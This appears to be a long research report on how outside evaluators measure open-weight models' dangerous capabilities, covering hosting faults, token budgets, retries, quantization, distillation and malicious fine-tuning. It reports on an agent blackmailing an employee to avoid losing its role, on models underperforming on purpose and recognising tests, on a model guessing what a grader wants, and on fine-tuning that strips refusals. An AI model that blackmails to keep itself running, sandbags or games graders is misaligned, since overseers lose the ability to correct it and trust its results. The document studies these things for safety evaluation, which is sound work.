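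A model that answers 80% of questions correctly scores 72% if one request in ten fails and failures count as wrong answers. Epoch AI counted errors this way only to compare hosts, and it normally removes them before publishing a score. A less careful evaluator might not check for them. Amazon's fault would be especially easy to miss because the answers arrive complete and look normal, and only a comparison of the three reasoning levels reveals it.

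Hosts were noticeably worse at running GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than the established Qwen3. Evaluators are under pressure to publish soon after a release, when the software has the most bugs. Their early scores may be about right for a criminal who rents the same service that week, but they are too low for anyone who uses the model a few months later, after the hosts have fixed the bugs.

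Moonshot has published a tool that checks whether other companies' copies of its Kimi models use tools as reliably as the copy on its own service. An evaluator could also use the developer's service as the reference, unless the exam questions must stay private. Evaluators who run the model on their own machines, as CAISI did, avoid relying on other companies' copies and keep the questions private, but this takes more work.

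On a simple exam, these faults don't seem to leave much of a mark once evaluators take care. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with the ones that eight developers had published or endorsed:

| Model | Developer's figure | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
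| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. For a single model, Epoch AI's test could only have detected a gap of at least about 4 to 6 points, but the average gap is 0.7 points, and for the last four models, which are open-weight, it is almost zero. So on a multiple-choice exam, a competent outsider can get nearly the same score from an open model as its developer can. The table covers only one exam, though, and each model gives only one answer per question. An agent that takes 200 actions has many more chances to run into a cut-off reply or a badly described tool.

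### How much computing the model may use

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, UK AISI varied the token budget for three successive Anthropic models and three successive OpenAI models on five non-hacking tests. A model could submit answers repeatedly until it ran out of tokens or started repeating itself. In half of the runs, it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the system had saved the answer.

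The researchers recorded how many tokens each run had used when the first correct answer appeared, so one long run also shows what the result would have been at every lower token limit. The table gives the average gain from raising the usual limit to the study's limit. Where the usual limit varies, the table shows the highest one.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain |
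|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The first two gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. More tokens can also help on the two software tests, where the gains were small but the usual limits were already high. UK AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on these two tests by about 25%. HealthBench's usual limit is tiny, yet the models gained almost nothing from 600 times as many tokens. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work,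 for example by running a program, and least where it gets little feedback.

An agent that attacks a computer gets constant feedback because each command either works or fails. All ten models that the study covered on short hacking tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On UK AISI's 32-step cyber range, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 after getting stuck early and Mythos Preview after completing most of the steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier study of seven models, found no levelling off on its ranges.

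Token limits affect long tasks most. UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. If this holds for attacks, a test with a limit of 100 million tokens can't show whether a model could carry out an attack that would take a skilled person a week, because even a capable model would run out of tokens before finishing.

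Newer models gain more from extra tokens mainly because they solve harder tasks, and do so more reliably. For models released over the past year, UK AISI's estimate of the growth rate in hacking ability was about 60% higher with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A low token limit can therefore lead evaluators to underestimate how quickly models are improving, as well as how capable they are.

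The study tested no open-weight models, so it doesn't show how much they gain from a larger budget. If they behave like closed models from several months earlier, they gain less than the newest closed models do, and a test with a small budget would understate the gap. UK AISI's comparison at 50 million tokens doesn't rule this out, because open models could keep pace with the same older closed models while the newest closed models pulled further ahead.

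Evaluators could avoid much of this error fairly cheaply. UK AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive one. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Many academic groups could afford this, although they would also need the tasks and machines that can run for long periods without interruption.

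Readers often can't tell how many tokens or attempts an evaluator allowed a model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* looked at 61 sources of published scores, including developers' reports, papers and leaderboards. Of these, 69% did not report a token limit and 56% did not report how many times the model tried each task.

### What repeated attempts are worth

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

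1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts and 90% in 22. An evaluator who reports only the average result of single attempts can make a model look much less useful to a patient attacker than it is.

The formula is easy to misuse because p is usually an average over many tasks. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is 10%, but ten attempts per task would solve only about 45% of the tasks, because retries don't help on the impossible half.

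Results on HealthBench show how large this error can be. Suppose an answer counts as a success if it scored above the median for the whole study. By that measure, one long run succeeded 50% of the time. Extra tokens hardly helped on this test, so each of ten runs with a tenth of the tokens should have had nearly the same chance. If the attempts had been independent and the questions equally hard, at least one of the ten would have succeeded on 99.9% of the questions, but the actual figure was 78%.

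Retrying also has more drawbacks in a real attack than in an evaluation. Suppose each failed attempt gives the defenders a 20% chance of noticing and locking the attacker out. If each attempt has a p = 10% chance of success, the chance of succeeding within ten attempts falls from 65% to about 34%, and further attempts could not raise it above 36%. Retrying has the fewest drawbacks when an attacker can practise on a private copy of the target, as someone writing an attack on a web browser can. In a biology laboratory, one retry can take weeks and use up materials.

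The formula also assumes that the attacker can recognize a success. A hacker knows when an attack has worked, but a novice with ten different answers to a virology question may not know which one is right, and may then be no more likely to act on a correct answer than after a single attempt. In the UK AISI study, models that were told whether each answer was right gained 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam between their first and last submissions, while models without that information gained 9. Even the 9 points overstate the improvement, because the study counted a question as solved if any submitted answer was correct. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

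Even when an attacker can recognize success, splitting a fixed budget into more attempts can make success less likely. An attacker with 100 million tokens could make one long attempt on UK AISI's range or ten attempts of 10 million each. No model has completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so the ten short attempts would almost certainly all fail. In the UK AISI study, splitting the budget ten ways raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61% but added only 3 points on FrontierMath. Three of the newest models scored lower on FrontierMath after the split.

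Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which takes both effects into account. This is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a $2 run succeeds 1% of the time, a $10 run 20% of the time and a $60 run 25% of the time. The cost per success is then $200, $50 and $240 respectively. An evaluator who tried only the $2 runs would conclude that the attack costs four times as much as it needs to. An attacker using an open-weight model can choose the run length freely, so the lowest figure is the relevant one.

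### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Trying several setups shows which works best, but not how far the best one falls short of what the model can do. To measure that gap, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. One way is to take a model with a known ability and hide that ability on purpose.

In 2024, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced models that perform well only if the prompt contains a password. Without it, they imitate a much weaker model. Researchers can use the password to get the true score, then try to match that score without it. The difference between the two scores is the elicitation gap.

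The paper reports that simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do, but that fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover the capabilities locked behind the password. This favours evaluators who have the weights, but someone has to write the examples. Writing them is easy for school mathematics, harder for expert hacking, and potentially dangerous for biological weapons.

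Hidden abilities should be harder to recover on programming tasks than on multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so a prompt that recovers most of the ability recovers most of the score, but a program may need hundreds of correct tokens in a row. If a prompt restored enough skill to get each token right 99% of the time, a 200-token program in which every token matters would work only about 13% of the time. An evaluator who tested a prompt only on multiple-choice questions could wrongly conclude that it also brings out the model's full ability to write attack code.

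A password lock is an artificial weakness that the researchers designed to imitate models that underperform on purpose, but their post on *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* argues that the results have some relevance to any model that could do better than it does. That seems right, but the researchers know which abilities they have hidden, whereas an evaluator with a new model doesn't know which ones to look for. A high recovery rate in these experiments is therefore an optimistic guide to how well evaluators would do in practice.

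So far, deliberate underperformance looks like a small source of error. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but found no evidence that they try to do so spontaneously. That finding covers models up to 2025. Deliberate underperformance is also hard to detect because it is meant to look like a lack of skill.

### Models that recognize a test

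A model might behave differently if it recognizes that someone is testing it. Researchers mostly study this by giving a model scenarios that tempt it to misbehave and searching its written reasoning for remarks such as "this is probably a test". In one well-known scenario from Anthropic, an agent that is about to lose its role at a company can blackmail an employee to try to keep it.

UK AISI ran the blackmail scenario on Kimi K2.5, which mentioned being tested in about a quarter of the runs. It was about as likely to resort to blackmail when it mentioned this as when it didn't. Other researchers saw the same in a different scenario, where the model mentioned a test only about 7% of the time. GLM-5, however, showed signs of behaving better when it recognized the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites more direct experiments by Knecht and colleagues,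 who added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models or removed them. This had at most small effects on the models' answers. The paper also cites work that did find an effect on how often models took covert actions, and a general tendency for models that mention a test to behave more safely.

These comparisons have a serious weakness, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. UK AISI asked two versions of Claude Opus, after the fact, whether they had been in a test. The share of tests that the model identified rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while the share of runs in which it mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11% to 2.3%. If Kimi K2.5 behaves similarly, it silently recognized the test in many of the runs counted as ones in which it didn't. Equal blackmail rates in the two groups would then be weak evidence of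 how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models extremely rarely mentioned being tested in its own experiments, and it gives the same warning.

With open weights, researchers can try to change whether the model believes it is being tested. In a method called steering, they record the model's internal activity on a sentence about a test and on one about real use, then add the difference to the model's calculations while it works. UK AISI tried this on GLM-5 in the blackmail scenario. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that the team also steered with the difference in activity between a book on a top shelf and a book on a bottom shelf, which should have had no effect. It changed the blackmail rate about as much as the intended steering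 did. Pushing towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, and pushing towards the top shelf led the model to remark that it was in a test and behave well. So a change in behaviour after steering isn't good evidence that belief in a test caused the original behaviour.

Published rates of test recognition vary too much to compare. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports figures from Neo Research of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These also come from a version of Anthropic's scenario. In a small audit of Kimi K3, Anzen Research read 100 transcripts by hand and found an explicit remark about a test in every one. Two AI graders missed the remark in 7 and 27 transcripts respectively, because they saw only part of the longer ones. The model named the scenario, "agentic misalignment", in 42 transcripts and Anthropic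 in 53. Kimi K3's training data probably included descriptions of the scenario, so its behaviour in that scenario is a poor guide to how it would behave in an unfamiliar one.

Almost all of this work is about whether a model will do something harmful rather than whether it can. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the worry would be that a model solves fewer hacking tasks when it suspects a test, but none of these experiments measured that. A model that recognizes an ordinary exam may well try harder. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 runs on biology tasks in which Kimi-K3 kept reasoning about a "grader", even on tasks that had none, and spent many tokens guessing what the test's author wanted. Good guesses would raise its score above what a real user would get, though under a tight token limit the tokens spent guessing would lower it.

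### Which tests lose most to inexpert elicitation

Inexpert evaluation lowers scores least on multiple-choice exams. Independent scores on GPQA Diamond closely match the developers', and changing the prompt made no measurable difference to gpt-oss's score. The main sources of error, faulty hosting and badly parsed answers, are easy to find by reading through the failures. An inexpert evaluator who does that should get a score within a few points of an expert's. Exams with written answers are the next least affected. Models gained about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam from a larger budget and repeated submissions, but almost nothing on HealthBench from a larger budget alone. Nobody has published a similar experiment on the virology exams.

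A poor setup lowers scores far more on tests of agents than on single questions, and probably most on long attacks, because small losses multiply over many steps. Suppose an agent completes each step 98% of the time with a good setup and 95% of the time with a mediocre one. The difference is only 3 points on a single step, but over 32 steps in a row, the agent succeeds 52% of the time with the good setup and 19% with the mediocre one. A scaffold that is slightly worse at every step can therefore make a capable agent look weak, and a low token limit can cut off an attack before it finishes.

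If an inexperienced group reports that an open-weight model did badly on a biology exam, the model probably lacks the knowledge the exam tests. If the same group reports that the model failed a simulated network attack, the failure is weak evidence that an expert couldn't get it to succeed. Plotting the score against the number of tokens used would help readers judge such a result, and it requires no extra runs. If the score is still rising at the token limit, the model could have done better with more tokens.

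## Tests of quantized and distilled versions

Many people who download an open model run different weights from the ones its developer released, because the original is too big for their machines. Some use a quantized version, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Others use a distilled version, a smaller model trained on the original's outputs. An evaluator's choice of which version to test can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is.

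### How quantization works

Most models start out with 16 bits per parameter. To quantize a parameter w, a program picks a step size s and replaces w with the nearest multiple of s:

w → s · round(w/s)

The computer then stores only the whole number round(w/s), plus one copy of s for each group of parameters. With b bits there are only 2^b possible whole numbers, so fewer bits mean bigger steps. Suppose the parameters in a group lie between about −0.8 and 0.7, and one of them is 0.23:

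| Bits | Possible values | Step size | 0.23 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.006 | 0.228 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each bit removed roughly doubles the largest possible rounding error. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ limit the harm from these errors by running sample text through the model and protecting the parameters that most affect its output.

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits, because each parameter needs two bytes. It takes up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits, 1.4 at 4 bits, and 0.7 at 2 bits, plus a little for the step sizes.

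Some developers train models to work at low precision, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking, which it released at 4 bits. The model is 594 gigabytes, against 1.03 terabytes for the earlier Kimi K2, which also has a trillion parameters (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). The 4-bit version is the original, so evaluators can test it without losing any of the model's capability. One programmer ran it on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. They produced only about 15 tokens a second, so an agent would need more than 18 hours to write a million tokens.

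Third parties make many other quantized copies by compressing the model after its release, which usually loses some accuracy. A "4-bit score" can therefore come from either a model performing at its full level or a copy made less accurate by compression.

### What fewer bits cost

Quantizing a large model to 4 bits lowers its scores on ordinary exams very little. In *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 nine tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. It averaged 83.5% at its original 8 bits and 82.7% at 4 bits.

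Below 4 bits, the result depends heavily on the method and the task. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), Lian, Krichene and colleagues used several methods to compress Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table shows some of their results, including those for HQQ, a method that uses no sample text. AIME is a hard mathematics competition, and the general tasks test common sense and broad knowledge.

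| Version | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | General tasks | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 86.7% | 71% | 73.0% | – |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 86.7% | 74% | 73.0% | +4% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 83.3% | 72% | 71.7% | +14% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 83.3% | 74% | 71.3% | +19% |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 73.3% | 64% | 68.7% | +33% |
| 3 bits, HQQ | 63.3% | 66% | 70.7% | +60% |

AIME has only 30 questions, so small differences in score are not meaningful, but the 3-bit HQQ version got seven more wrong than the original. It lost just over two points on the general tasks. A long chain of reasoning gives small errors more chances to spoil the answer. Smaller models lose more accuracy. 3-bit AWQ quantization cut a 4-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 76.7% to 20%.

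The last column matters for any test with a token limit. If the 3-bit HQQ version also needed 60% more tokens on hacking tasks, a limit of 50 million tokens would let it do only as much work as the original could do with 31 million. Its score would fall even on tasks it could finish with more tokens. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that across 28 combinations of model and method, the versions that lost the most accuracy also tended to reason the longest. But an earlier study, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), found no increase in length.

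Quantization can severely damage a model while barely changing its score on an easy test. *ProQuant* (2026) reports results for existing methods that store most of a model's parameters at an average of 2.5 bits each. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's score fell from 96% to between 94% and 95%. On harder mathematics it fell from 95% to between 40% and 52%, and on a test of calling software tools it fell from 63% to 30%.

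Long inputs are another weak point, which matters for agents because they keep rereading a growing history. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on tasks that included inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than one point on average, and the three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8 to 6.9 points. The losses varied widely between models. With the 4-bit method that popular software uses by default, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points on a task of finding facts in long texts, while the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 72B lost nothing.

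The closest thing to a measurement of how compression affects hazardous knowledge is the change in scores on GPQA Diamond, the science exam. In *GSQ*, Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) compressed most of Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model released at 4 bits, to about 2 bits. The model held up well in mathematics and programming, but its GPQA Diamond score fell from 89% to 77%, so its errors about doubled. They suspected that the drop was partly due to the sample text they had used to guide the rounding, which was mostly mathematics and code. They then compressed a smaller Qwen model twice. It scored 84% on GPQA Diamond before compression, 71% after compression guided by the same sample text, and 77% after compression guided by a broader mix. About half of the Qwen model's loss therefore came from the choice of sample text rather than the number of bits.

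An evaluator who finds that one 2-bit copy of a model does poorly on biology questions can't conclude that every 2-bit copy would. *Right On Q* (2026) supports this with a method that trains the compressed model on its own reasoning. At 2 bits, a 4-billion-parameter model compressed this way beat an 8-billion-parameter model compressed by any of the rival methods.

### Agents at lower precision

An agent's score can hide the damage from quantization because the agent notices failures and tries again. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, ran open models as customer-service agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Each agent talked to a simulated customer and used software tools to solve the customer's problem. One model, Gemma-4-31B, solved 66.7% of its telephone-company cases at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a difference well within the noise.

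In the logs, the 4-bit version made 1,646 calls to tools it didn't have, up from 649 at 16 bits. Nearly all of these calls were to tools that only the customer could use, and the 16-bit version had made the same mistakes. The final score barely moved because the test allowed ten failed calls per case. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results from the logs, counting a case as solved only if the agent had made at most two failed calls, the 4-bit version fell 16.7 points behind.

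UK AISI's cyber range is similarly forgiving, since it has no penalty for setting off alarms. A 4-bit agent might do as well there as the original but get caught more often on a defended network, where each failed action could alert a defender. This wouldn't be true of every model, since only two of the ten combinations of model and task in the study showed a significant rise in errors. A better scaffold can also help. When a prompt made the 4-bit Gemma diagnose each failed call and reminded it which tools it had, it solved 71.3% of cases, more than the 16-bit version did without that help.

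*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant loss of performance at 4 bits in agents that write and run programs. But the test was very hard for these models, so it could have missed a substantial loss. The largest model solved 13.9% of the problems at 16 bits and about 11% at 4 bits, a fall of roughly a fifth. The smallest model had 27 successes at 16 bits, 17 of them without running any code first. After compression with AWQ it had 25, all after running code and seeing the result. A test that gives the agent no way to run its code might therefore find a much larger loss.

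Most of the evidence suggests that 8-bit quantization has little effect on performance. Jang and colleagues found no significant fall in any agent's score. However, *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025) reported that 8-bit quantization sharply reduced a research agent's success on Humanity's Last Exam and made it retry 3.5 times as often. That study rounded the model's intermediate calculations as well as its weights, which may explain the difference, although *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* found almost no loss from rounding both on tests without tools.

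### Refusals after compression

Quantization can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured refusals of such requests in quantized copies of six small models. In 7 of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers held up. In copies made with Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular on home computers, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points.

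Quantization can also make a model refuse more often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B was 6.2 points more likely to continue a harmful reply that Kaya had started. Random changes to the weights of the same size as the rounding errors had almost no effect on average. The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, and nobody could have predicted them from the number of bits. At 8 bits, up to a tenth of individual verdicts changed, but the overall rates stayed the same.

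Some users also compress the KV cache, the model's working memory of the conversation. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), refusal rates mostly held steady down to 4 bits but dropped steeply at 2 bits, with Gemma-2-9B's rate falling from 73% to 13%. But compression this heavy may also keep a model from giving useful answers, so fewer refusals do not necessarily make it more dangerous.

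All of these models are small, and attackers can remove refusals anyway. Scoring refusals is a bigger problem for evaluators. If evaluators count refusals as wrong answers, a compressed copy that refuses less could score higher than the original on a virology exam without knowing any more virology.

### CAISI's precision check

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits instead of 16 because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to its own users. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 to show that quantization had not seriously harmed the model's performance.

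This check would probably have caught a badly damaged copy, since both tests are hard and need long reasoning. But it could easily miss a small loss, such as 3 points on GPQA Diamond, where CAISI's score has a standard error of 2 points. CAISI also doesn't say which version Z.ai used for its own tests. If Z.ai used the 8-bit version too, the matching scores show that CAISI's installation worked, but not how much was lost in going from 16 bits to 8.

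Neither exam involves tools, so the check could also miss a rise in failed tool calls like the one in Gemma-4-31B. Jang and colleagues found almost no such damage at 8 bits, so CAISI's hacking scores for GLM-5.2 are probably at most slightly too low. CAISI could test this by running a few ExploitBench tasks at both precisions and counting the failed calls as well as the flags. An evaluator who relies on a hosting company has to check the precision as well as look for the other faults that hosts can introduce.

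### Small versions of a released model

In one form of distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of its own large model and releases both. DeepSeek did this with R1, using 800,000 training examples to turn existing Qwen and Llama models into small reasoning models.

Zhao and colleagues gave one of these models, with 32 billion parameters, the same nine tests as the full R1. It averaged 77.8%, while the full R1, which is about 21 times its size, averaged 83.5%. The table shows six of the tests, and its last column compares the odds of a right answer.

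| Test | Full R1 | Distilled version | Odds, full relative to distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.0% | 82.2% | 2.2 |
| CMMLU (general knowledge, in Chinese) | 90.4% | 83.9% | 1.8 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.5% | 69.6% | 1.5 |
| MATH 500 (mathematics) | 95.5% | 93.7% | 1.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 69.6% | 61.9% | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.2% | 57.1% | 1.3 |

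The small version lost more factual knowledge than reasoning ability, perhaps because a small model has less room to store facts. If this pattern is general, a distilled model's mathematics scores will overstate how much it knows about laboratory biology. But one pair of models isn't enough to establish a general pattern, and the small version lost no more on the science exam, which needs both knowledge and reasoning, than it did on mathematics.

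The R1 results don't support the common criticism that distilled models do well on familiar benchmarks and badly on anything new. The LiveCodeBench problems were newer than those in the other eight tests, dating from August 2024 to January 2025, the month of R1's release. Yet the distilled version's performance, measured in odds, dropped less on LiveCodeBench than on seven of the other tests. This is only a weak test of the criticism, because new programming puzzles still resemble old ones. A long agent task in an unfamiliar setting would be a better test, but Zhao and colleagues didn't include one.

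### Open models trained on a closed model's outputs

In the other form of distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a competitor's closed model. Outsiders rarely know whether this has happened or on what scale. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

It is hard to test whether distilled models do worse on new tasks, because there is no list of which models were trained on the outputs of which others. Open models lag further behind closed models on private benchmarks than on public ones, as we would expect if distilled models did worse on new tasks, but differences in subject matter could account for much of that. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by the same amount on CAISI's public and private software tests.

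The Decoder uses distillation to explain why Kimi K3 is weak at building exploits despite its strong general scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but little about exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with these filters switched off, so they measured skills that Moonshot could hardly have copied through the public service.

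This explanation is plausible, but the evidence fits others just as well:

- Kimi K3 could reach the flawed code and trigger faults but never took over the program. The filters could have caused that pattern, but the later stages are harder for every model.
- Kimi K3's ExploitBench score of 32% is far below the leaders' 76% but much closer to the 41% that CAISI measured for GPT-5.5, a closed model from April 2026. Being a few months behind would be enough to explain most of its weakness.
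- CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. If a shortage of hacking answers from closed models held back open models in general, its lag in hacking should be the longer one.
- Anthropic restricts dangerous biology as well, yet Kimi K3 had the best score of 13 open models on two of SecureBio's four biology exams. The exams leave out the most hazardous questions, though, so the filters may have let similar material through.

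Filters also don't stop all transfer of dangerous skills. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a closed model's harmless-looking outputs recovered about 40% of a capability gap in chemistry.

Moonshot may simply have spent less effort on hacking. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically on hacking tasks and reported scores close to those of the best closed models within weeks of the Kimi K3 assessment. If a developer can catch up that quickly, Kimi K3's weakness is little evidence of what its successors will be able to do.

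### What different attackers can run

The results for DeepSeek-R1 show what an attacker gives up by using less memory. The sizes cover only the model itself, and running it takes more memory. With a 32,000-token context, the full model at 4 bits needs 568 gigabytes in total. The size of the distilled version is an estimate based on its number of parameters.

| Version of DeepSeek-R1 | Size | Average on nine tests |
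|---|---|---|
| Full model, 8 bits | 670 GB | 83.5% |
| Full model, 4 bits | 377 GB | 82.7% |
| Full model, 3 bits, standard method | 298 GB | 81.4% |
| Full model, 3 bits, Zhao and colleagues' method | 281 GB | 83.0% |
| Full model, 2.7 bits on average | 212 GB | 82.6% |
| Distilled version, 4 bits | about 19 GB | 77.9% |

Someone with a single ordinary computer could run only the last of these. Testing the full model would overstate what that person could do by about six points on average, and by nearly nine on general knowledge. The gap will probably be larger for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, because it needs 700 gigabytes even at 2 bits per parameter. A home user would have to pick a different, much smaller model. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes one that its developer compressed to about 2 bits per parameter to fit into 24 gigabytes. The developer calls the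 compression "lossy by design" but argues that a bigger model at fewer bits is the best use of limited memory.

However, few attackers have to run the model on their own computer, since even a full-length range run with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost UK AISI only about a dollar. The full model's score is therefore a fair guide to what attackers can do through a hosting company, as long as the company doesn't notice and cut them off. The score is too high mainly for people who insist on working offline.

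Evaluators with little hardware can make the opposite error and underestimate a model. An academic group with one standard eight-processor machine can't load R1 at 8 bits, so it may test a compressed or distilled version instead. A 4-bit version will usually score close to the original, but a poor 3-bit method could make the score far too low, as when Qwen3-30B fell 23 points on AIME. A criminal group or government with enough machines to run the original would then be more capable than the test suggests. The error also makes the open model look further behind closed models than it is.

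A group doesn't need much money to avoid using a badly compressed copy. Dadgarnia and colleagues compressed Kimi-K2.5 in 24 hours on a single machine with eight high-end processors, and anyone can then download the result. So a low score from one compressed copy can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a better one, even though the original model hasn't changed.

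## Fine-tuning a model to find its worst case

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to answer questions it used to refuse, and further training may also improve its skill at a dangerous task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove a model's safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern.

An evaluator who tests only the released version of a model can badly underestimate what attackers could do by fine-tuning it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training, a copy scored above OpenAI's expert standard of about 20%.

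Malicious fine-tuning is a way to look for such hidden abilities before an attacker does. A risk assessor trains a private copy of the model to do harmful tasks, then gives it the same tests as the original. The copy's score is still a lower bound on the worst case, because a real attacker might train the model better, but it should be much closer than the released version's score.

### OpenAI's imitation attacker

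OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It had postponed the release in July to do more safety testing, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

OpenAI imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect data on the dangerous subject and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker also has good systems for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The cost of the training run may not be the main obstacle. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the model's run at 2.1 million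 processor-hours, or about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The attacker would more likely lack the expertise, the data and the money for failed attempts.

The training had two parts. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on the science exam GPQA. The second part trained the model in the dangerous subject. Biology training used expert questions, faulty laboratory procedures and practice at searching the web. Hacking training used flag-finding challenges that the model attempted with a command line and a browser. OpenAI described the training only in outline and kept the resulting weights private.

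OpenAI wanted to know whether these copies would reach the level that its safety policy calls "High". In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI mainly compared the copies with o3, a closed model of its own that it had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals. It also tested three rival open models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

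### Higher scores in biology

The extra training substantially raised the model's scores on many biology tests. The table compares the tuned copy with people and other models on OpenAI's four main tests. The human standards are OpenAI's own. A consensus score counts the answer most experts gave.

| Test | Human standard | Tuned gpt-oss against people | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
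| Long questions on creating biological threats | about 20% | Above | Worse | Within the noise of all three |
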